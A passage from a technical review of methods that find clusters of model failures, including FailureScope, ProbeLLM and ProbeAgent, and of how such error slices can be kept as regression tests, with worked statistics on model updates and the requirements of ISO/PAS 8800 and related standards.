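The names are also doubtful because, in an earlier version with 15 clusters, GPT-5.4-nano judged that only 54.7% of sampled tasks matched their cluster's name. The figure was 93.3% for arithmetic clusters.

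Saban also tested whether the clusters help assess a new model with few questions. For each model, the method built clusters from the other 17, sampled questions from every cluster and ranked the clusters by how badly the held-out model did. Kendall's τ measures how well this ranking agrees with the one from all the questions, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no relation. With 50 questions, τ was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for sampling evenly from the benchmarks and 0.34 for random sampling. With 100 questions, the cluster method fell to 0.74 and sampling by benchmark reached 0.76. The advantage is therefore limited to small tests, and to ranking FailureScope's own clusters, regardless of what caused the failures in them.

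### ProbeLLM: searching for new failures

FailureScope sorts existing questions. *ProbeLLM*, from February 2026, describes a method that writes new ones and looks for more failures near those it has already found. It begins with benchmark questions that the model answered wrongly and builds a tree from them:

1. Choose between a broad search, which writes questions on new topics, and a local search, which makes small changes to an earlier question.
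2. Choose an earlier question to build on.
3. Have another language model write a new question, using web search or Python to work out the correct answer.
4. Put the question to the model under test, have a judge compare the two answers, and update the counts along that branch of the tree.

The method makes its choices with a score that rewards both past failures and neglected branches:

score = failures / n + β × √(ln N / n)

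Here n is the number of times the search has tried a branch, N is the number of times it has tried the parent branch, and β is the weight given to exploration. Suppose β is 1 and N is 20. A branch with six failures in ten tries scores 1.15, while one with one failure in two tries scores 1.72. The search picks the second because two tries are too few to estimate its failure rate well.

After the search, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure. The method embeds each question together with its description and groups the embeddings with HDBSCAN. Including the description means that different kinds of mistake on one topic can end up in different clusters. To name a cluster, a language model reads its most typical failures, along with failures at its edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs can keep the cluster's description from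 being too broad.

The researchers tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. Error rates ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on language understanding to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on Python exercises. The search favours questions similar to earlier failures, so these rates are unsuitable as estimates of ordinary performance.

### Why more errors may mean more clusters

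Across the 12 models, average error rate and number of clusters had a correlation of 0.864. The researchers conclude that models with more errors fail in more diverse ways. But each model answered 500 questions, so a higher error rate also gave the clustering algorithm more failures to divide. If clusters have similar sizes, more failures will produce more clusters even when the failures are no more varied.

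The published cluster sizes support this explanation. The table shows the four models for which they are available.

| Model | Approximate failures out of 500 | Clusters | Average cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 12.6 |

Llama had 1.9 times as many failures as DeepSeek and 1.9 times as many clusters. Claude and Ministral follow this pattern less closely, so the number of failures may not fully explain the number of clusters. Clustering an equal number of failures from each model, say 200, would show whether the models still differ in their number of clusters.

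A second experiment compared generations of models on four benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Average error rate | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 81% | 16 |
| Ministral 3 8B | December 2025 | 57% | 16 |

The OpenAI models follow the same pattern, but the two Mistral models have the same number of clusters despite very different error rates. The number of clusters also changes with the questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 had ten clusters instead of five, with a similar error rate of 32%.

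Some of the failures may be due to wrong reference answers. Human reviewers agreed with every judge decision they checked but considered only 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If that rate held for GPT-5.2, wrong reference answers could account for up to about a fifth of its errors. The share would be smaller for weaker models.

### Can people learn a model's failure patterns?

An accurate description of a failure pattern could help users decide when not to rely on a model. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people such patterns for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU questions, but this did not make them more accurate when working with the model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason, which could have been that there were no patterns worth teaching, that the methods failed to find them, or that accuracy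 was the wrong measure.

To find out whether patterns exist, they grouped questions by labels that people had already assigned. These labels were the subject of each question in MMLU and the skill each problem requires in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems. A group counted as a failure pattern if the model answered at least 33% of its questions wrong. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o from 2024 had one such group, which contained 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together contained 37.6%. The three Claude 3 models, also from 2024, had between four and seven.

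Failure patterns therefore exist, although some are very broad. All five mathematics subjects in MMLU passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo. Since the threshold does not depend on the model's overall error rate, this result shows that the model was poor at mathematics in general, not that it had an error slice within mathematics.

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether four methods could recover the known patterns:

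- Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the failures and asks what they have in common.
- D5 also shows it correct answers for contrast.
- IntegrAI, the method from the 2023 study, clusters embeddings and describes each cluster.
- Mapper graphs connect overlapping clusters and merge those with many errors.

For each known pattern, another language model, o3-mini, scored the best match from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The table gives the average scores.

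| Model and questions | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
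| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Descriptions that scored 4 were generally usable, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. Direct prompting most often scored highest, but scores exceeded 4 only on the MMLU mathematics questions. Each subject in that set was a known pattern, so a method could score well by listing the topics of the questions. Like precision-at-10, the scores don't account for false patterns.

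In a test of the third possibility, 20 people decided whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 MMLU questions. They then reviewed the 2023 study's automatically generated descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and repeated the task with the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting the model's failures, a statistically significant improvement.

The benefit varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. The study had no untaught group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. Teaching probably helped people judge when to use the model, but the study did not measure whether they answered more questions correctly.

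### Testing an explanation on new tasks

The JANUS method in *Measurement Under Selection* (June 2026) checks each suspected pattern on questions held back from the search. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about linked tables, including some they had deliberately made harder. The model was wrong on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed the difference.

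On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, SliceLine found groups with error rates of up to 93%, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties tested. One property had a gap of 36 percentage points in the first half of the data and only 5 in the second. In simulations with samples this small, JANUS detected a true 15-point gap less than 10% of the time, so it could easily have missed real weaknesses.

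The newest study covers agents, which are language models that take many steps and use tools to complete a task. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of models and agent software in November 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5. When an agent fails a task, the method proposes an explanation and writes new tasks, which the same agent then attempts. For example, if the agent finished a calculation but didn't save the report, the new tasks also require a saved file but differ in subject or format.

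An explanation counted as recurring behaviour if there were at least three new tasks to test it on and the same error appeared in at least two-thirds of them. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 25 had too few tasks to judge.

| Result on new tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of tasks | 20 |
| Error recurred in fewer tasks | 26 |
| Error never recurred | 48 |

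Only 21% of the 94 explanations with a verdict met the standard, and about half never recurred. The standard is fairly lenient, because one occurrence in several attempts at a task is enough. With three attempts, an error that an agent makes 40% of the time would appear on 78% of tasks. Since every new task includes the suspected trigger, the test can't show whether the agent would make the same mistake without it. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) addresses this by adding a suspected cause to questions a model answered correctly and removing it from those it got wrong.

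Two annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions in *ProbeAgent* and rejected 83% of similar descriptions from other groups. But as in the COCO study, a description can fit the failures it came from without predicting new ones.

Writing valid tests was difficult. Automatic checks and a reviewing model rejected 68% of Huang and colleagues' 1,451 attempts to build a task. The most common fault, in 565 attempts, was a checker that rewarded a shortcut. This difficulty matters for tools such as *CASPER* (2026), which uses slices to choose which tests to rerun after a language-model system changes.

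The number of failure types depended on the settings as much as it did in FailureScope. The 1,244 failures formed 565 groups, only 27 of which contained failures from more than one combination of model and software. In a test on 961 failures, removing a rule that keeps the failures within each group similar reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, and one of the 23 held 650 failures.

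## Keeping a discovered slice as a regression test class

Software teams usually keep a test for each bug they fix and rerun it on every new version, in case a later change brings the bug back. An engineer who has found an error slice, such as stop signs partly covered by snow, may likewise want to keep it as a regression class, a fixed group of inputs for checking whether each new version of the model performs worse on them.

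### Why one test cannot stand for a slice

One test can represent a classical equivalence class because the program should treat every member the same way. An error slice is defined only by its failure rate, so any single member may pass or fail, and one test isn't enough to represent the slice.

Suppose a detector misses 30% of snow-covered stop signs. A test on one photograph would pass 70% of the time. Ten photographs would all pass only 3% of the time, so they would usually reveal the weakness, but they could not show whether a new version had made it worse. For road images, Cheng and Yan proposed splitting a slice until the detector gives the same result on every image in each piece. The pieces would rarely stay uniform after an update, because a new version makes different mistakes.

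A slice needs to be tested on a sample of its inputs. Yang and colleagues, who built SemSlicer, compare slices with equivalence classes, but note that a single model mistake does not count as a bug and that a slice should come from a distribution of inputs that practitioners care about. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) apply this to regression testing in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. When they switched between five GPT-3.5 models from 2022 and 2023 on the task of detecting toxic comments, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Separate tests for every prediction would fail constantly, while overall accuracy would not show where the problem was. They propose one test per slice, which fails only if performance on that slice changes by more than a threshold.

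### What a regression class needs

A list of failing images from a slice discovery method is not yet a regression class. The team also needs:

- a membership rule that ignores the model's errors and still works after the embedding has changed;
- fresh, correctly labelled members that the discovery method did not search;
- a limit on the failure rate, tied to a hazard;
- a rule for retiring the images.

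Many discovered slices lack a lasting rule for deciding which inputs belong to them. Spotlight's regions lie in the last hidden layer of the tested network, and after retraining, the same region may contain unrelated images. Domino and MCSD can use a separate network, so their embeddings stay the same as long as the team keeps an exact copy of it. But Domino's mixture model also depends on the tested network's predictions.

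Simple slicing rules last longer. Yang and colleagues examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations, and found 17 kinds of rule. Nearly all used existing annotations or something a short program could compute. Most depended only on properties of the input, such as its language or subject, but a few used the value or format of the model's answer, which can change with every version of the model.

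A model makes mistakes when it applies a rule, even one written in plain words. Suppose a detector misses 30% of snow-covered signs and 5% of others, and 80% of the photographs the rule selects actually show snow-covered signs. The measured miss rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If someone improves the rule so that 90% of its selections show them, the measured rate rises to 27.5%, although the detector has not changed. The same shift can happen without the team's knowledge if the rule relies on an online language model. Ma and colleagues report that OpenAI had updated the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023 without making the change visible to developers. Storing the list of members along with the rule avoids the problem.

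A regression class needs fresh members because the original ones were selected for being errors, and a new model can do better on those even if it is worse overall. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), Ricci, Biondi and colleagues trained one network on half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and a new network of the same design on all of them. The error rate on the original categories rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, yet their figures imply that the new network was right on about a quarter of the images the old one had got wrong. A team that had kept only the old network's mistakes as a regression class would have seen accuracy rise from 0% to about 25% and wrongly concluded that the new network was better on the original categories.

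### Tying the limit to a hazard

Hawkins (2025) derives a limit on how often a traffic-sign detector may miss a stop sign in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide from the British standards body BSI. Engineers first use a safety analysis to determine how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. They divide that number by the number of stop signs the car will meet over the same distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. Because the camera records many frames of each sign, they also consider the frame rate, the number of detections the car needs before it acts, and its stopping distance. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames that contain one within 80 metres.

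A detector can meet an average like this and still have an error slice. If it missed the same one of 20 signs in every frame and always detected the other 19, it would meet the 95% limit, but the car would drive past the missed sign. Hawkins therefore also requires the detector to reach its performance target across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

A limit for a newly discovered slice could come from the same calculation. Suppose the analysis allows one missed sign in 1,000, and one sign in 100 has snow on it. The detector could miss 10% of the snowy signs before those misses alone used up the allowance. If only one sign in 10,000 were snowy, the detector could miss them all and stay within the limit. That would be unacceptable to somebody who drives in snow all winter, so the team should also set a limit for driving in snow, however rare snow is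 across the fleet.

### One slice through a model update

Suppose the team collects photographs of 200 different snow-covered stop signs and runs the old and new versions of the detector on them. The old version misses 60. The new version finds 10 of those but misses 24 that the old one found.

| | New version finds the sign | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version found the sign | 116 | 24 | 140 |
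| Old version missed it | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The miss rate has risen from 30% to 37%. To check whether this could be chance, the team can use McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same inputs. The test uses only the 34 photographs on which the versions differ. If the update had made the detector neither better nor worse on such signs, each of the 34 would be equally likely to be a repair or a new failure. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would then have a probability of about 0.02. If the team instead treated 60 misses in 200 and 74 in 200 as separate samples, the probability would be about 0.14.

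The paired result is significant at the 5% level if the team tests only one regression class, but not after correcting for 20. Testing 20 classes at 5% each would produce an average of one false alarm per harmless update. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0025, which the result would meet only if at least 27 of the 34 changes were new failures.

The new version may be much worse even though the result is not significant, because the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the miss rate runs from about 1 to 13 points. For a safety-relevant model, the team could set the largest acceptable increase, say five points, and release the new version only if the whole interval lay below that. This update would fail that test, but with small samples, so would many harmless ones.

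Reducing the uncertainty takes many more photographs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% at the 5% significance level, the team would need about 1,370 photographs for each version if it used two independent samples. If it tested both versions on the same photographs, and results changed on 17% of them as in the example, it would need about 530. The stricter threshold for 20 classes raises that to about 1,000.

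These figures assume independent photographs. Ten frames of one sign are almost the same test, so the team should count signs instead of frames. A language model's outputs vary from run to run, so the team should run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update.

### Negative flips: new failures behind a better average

The 24 new failures are negative flips, inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Ricci and colleagues divide by all inputs, which gives 24/200, or 12%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the inputs that the old model got right, which gives 24/140, or 17%. A limit on the rate is ambiguous unless the team specifies the denominator.

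The change in accuracy after an update reflects only the difference between repairs and new failures, or negative flips. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example in which two updates change accuracy by the same amount, but the first causes one negative flip in ten inputs and the second causes three in ten.

Real updates follow the same pattern. When Ricci and colleagues replaced the old network with a larger one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. Even so, of all the images in those categories, the larger network misclassified 6.14% that the smaller one had classified correctly. The average still improved because the larger network corrected the smaller one's errors on about 9.4% of the images.

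Ricci and colleagues attribute many such failures to the added categories, which leave less room between the old ones. In a small test, adding dogs interfered with the recognition of cats. Their training method favours the old categories and gives extra weight to copying the correct answers of two earlier networks. It reduced the negative flip rate from 6.14% to between 3.5% and 3.8%, depending on the version, and lowered the overall error.

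Language models have negative flips too. Sheng and Lu studied five updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. But on the exercises they analyzed from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, the older models had solved between 43 and 125, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

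A team still has to run each new model version on its regression classes, because none of the signals Sheng and Lu tested could predict negative flips (inputs the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) on all tasks and updates. The old model's low confidence identified them fairly well on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to guessing. Other signals did better on some tasks and updates.

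New failures can also concentrate in one slice. Ma and colleagues used 174 GitHub discussions, and the 74 toxic ones made up 42.5% of the data but 90% of the new failures. Comments that attacked code made up 21.6% of the toxic discussions and 33.3% of the failures among them. This second result is less convincing than the overall imbalance because it rests on only 16 discussions, and the researchers pooled results from many model pairs and prompts, so the same few comments may have failed repeatedly.

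Some training methods directly limit negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that requires the negative flip rate to be zero or below a constant. But a limit on the whole dataset would not protect a small slice. If 40 of 1,000 road photographs show snow, a limit of 1% permits ten negative flips. All ten could be snow photographs, which would raise the failure rate on snow by as much as 25 percentage points.

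### Do slices persist?

A regression class is worth keeping only if the weakness can return or remain in later versions. No study appears to have discovered slices in one model and then followed them through retraining with other random seeds, later versions and changes in the data. The available evidence concerns single images or different models.

Individual mistakes largely persist from one network to the next. Ricci and colleagues trained every network from scratch, and the error rates they report let readers calculate how each new network did on the images its predecessor got right and wrong.

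| Update on ImageNet | Old mistakes still wrong | Old correct answers now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same network design, more categories | 75% | 12% |
| Larger network, more categories | 63% | 8% |

An image that the old network misclassified was therefore six to eight times as likely as the others to be misclassified after the update. A slice of such images would probably still have a high error rate. But some images are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and every network will appear to fail on them. Repeated errors on those images do not show that the network is still weak on a group with a common theme, such as snow.

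Evidence is mixed on whether different models fail on the same slices. When Chen and colleagues tested HiBug2, different detectors had largely the same worst slices, but different bear classifiers did not. Two versions of one model would probably differ less than these models did. Work on one slice can also improve or worsen a model's performance on another, as the teddy-bear repair showed.

A direct study would have to test separately whether the weakness persists and whether the method finds it consistently. To test persistence, researchers could discover slices in one network, turn each into a fixed rule, and measure how often ten networks that differ only in their random seed fail on fresh images that match the rule. To test consistency, they could rerun the method on each network and count how often it returns the same slice. The method might find a weakness in only three of the networks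 even though all ten have it. A team that waited for the method to report the slice again would then wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

Changes in the data make it harder to judge whether a failure persists. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that models tend to do worse on rare cases, so errors increase if those cases become common, as when a hospital's mix of patients changes. The mix can also change inside a slice. Suppose a detector misses 10% of signs with a little snow and 50% of signs with a lot. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the miss rate is 30%. If 70% of the signs in a later winter's sample have a lot of snow, the miss rate rises to 38%, even though the detector hasn't changed. When the team replaces its photographs, it should therefore rerun the old version of the detector on the new ones.

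### Retraining and reuse wear out the test

The obvious response to an error slice is to train on more images like those in it. In January 2024, the self-driving car company Cruise applied for a patent on a system that finds the attributes defining a slice and then searches for matching training data (Bien, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Automatic slice discovery and slice tuning for data mining in autonomous systems*). The patent is evidence that Cruise was interested in slice discovery, but not that the system worked or that the company used slices as regression tests.

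Images from a regression class no longer test the model once they enter the training data, because a network could memorise 200 photographs of snowy signs and still miss a new one. Holding some of the photographs out of training helps only if they are independent of the rest. If both sets show the same streets on the same day, the network may learn the streets instead of the signs. The team should therefore collect the two sets on different journeys or, for X-rays, from different hospitals.

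Even when no test image enters the training data, developers can try several repairs, check each against the regression class, and keep one that passes only by luck. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting and recommends keeping several test sets, consulting them rarely, and turning old ones into development data.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many images a test set needs if developers see only "pass" or "fail" after each attempt. After H attempts there are at most 2ᴴ possible sequences of results, and each could have led the developers to a different model. To keep the measured accuracy within ε of the true value for all of them, except with probability δ, the test set needs

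n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

For 32 attempts, a tolerance of five points and a δ of 0.0001, this requires 6,279 images. If the developers never saw the results, about 2,500 would be enough. Reducing the tolerance to one point raises the 6,279 to 156,955. Their system counts the attempts and sends an alarm when the test set reaches its limit. The team then supplies a new test set and gives the old one to the developers. The researchers also found methods that need far fewer labels for some common conditions, such as a limit on the share of predictions that change.

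Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 items in a day. For a rare slice, finding the images would be harder than labelling them. If 4% of road photographs show snow, the team would have to search about 157,000 photographs to find 6,279 with snow.

The team should retire a slice's images once it has trained on them or used them too many times, but keep the membership rule and use it to collect new images. It should keep the rule even after the model passes the test, since a later version may fail again. It should drop the rule only when the inputs it describes no longer occur, for example after a country replaces its road signs.

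### Slices that nobody has found

A model that passes every regression class may still have undiscovered error slices, since even the best method in the SpotCheck paper missed about half of the slices planted in COCO photographs. The known slices are also a poor sample of all slices, because discovery methods find broad slices more easily and engineers have usually tried to fix the ones they know about. We therefore can't use a good result on the known slices to estimate the failure rate on the others.

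An ordinary random test set gives an estimated upper limit on how many mistakes undiscovered slices could account for. The vehicle detector at the start made 50 mistakes on 1,000 photographs, 20 of them in snow. If a new version made no mistakes in snow and did the same elsewhere, 30 mistakes would remain. Some may belong to undiscovered slices and others to no slice, but together they affect about 3% of the photographs. The team should therefore keep a random test set alongside the regression classes and run slice discovery again on each new version.

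Rare conditions can be missing from the random set as well. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) accept that many inputs will remain untested and recommend a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs while the system is running. The National Academies warn that such monitors also make mistakes, because a network learns only the distinctions it needs for its training task.

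### What the safety and testing standards ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in series-production road vehicles. Hawkins lists its requirements, several of which bear on regression classes:

- Engineers must derive test cases with a suitable combination of the methods in ISO 26262, including equivalence classes and boundary values.
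- Every test case must have pass/fail criteria.
- Engineers must report any part of the input space where the AI system does not meet its safety requirements.

A discovered slice fits the third requirement well because its membership rule describes the part of the input space and its measured failure rate describes the weakness. Hawkins also has people outside the development team create the final test data, which helps keep it fresh.

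The first requirement again raises the problem that one photograph cannot represent a class. Hawkins's example avoids this by setting a minimum average precision over many images. But the requirements he lists do not specify how many images each class needs, how often a team may reuse them, or how to compare a new version with an old one. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on thresholds and quantitative targets, but its scope excludes the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

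The number of images needed soon becomes a difficulty. Hawkins divides six features of the environment into three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations, and requires data for every combination that can occur. At 200 images for each of the 1,728, the team would need 345,600 images, more than six times the roughly 52,000 in the dataset he uses. Snow is not among the six features. It could count as obscuration, but a high failure rate on snowy signs might then go unnoticed because they would be grouped with signs hidden by leaves or other vehicles. Under the standard, engineers are expected to refine their description of the input space as they learn more, so a team that discovered the snow slice could add snow to the description.

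ISO 21448, the companion standard to ISO 26262, also calls for data that represent the real world, but Sahu and Carlan say it gives no practical guidance on how to collect them. They propose adding test images that address a particular kind of defect and keeping those on which measured performance falls. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it favours failures, so the resulting error rate can't be used as an estimate for the whole slice.

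The newer ISO/IEC document *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (TS 42119-2, November 2025) explains how to apply an existing series of software testing standards to AI systems in general. Under its approach, testers choose tests based on the system's risks. Its table of contents includes data quality, model tests, test design techniques and coverage measures. It has no separate heading for error slices or for comparing model versions, so any guidance on them would come under a broader topic.

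Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2026) covers verification and validation through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026) covers statistical methods, which a team would need to set sample sizes and error limits for a regression class. Both documents were still drafts in February 2026.
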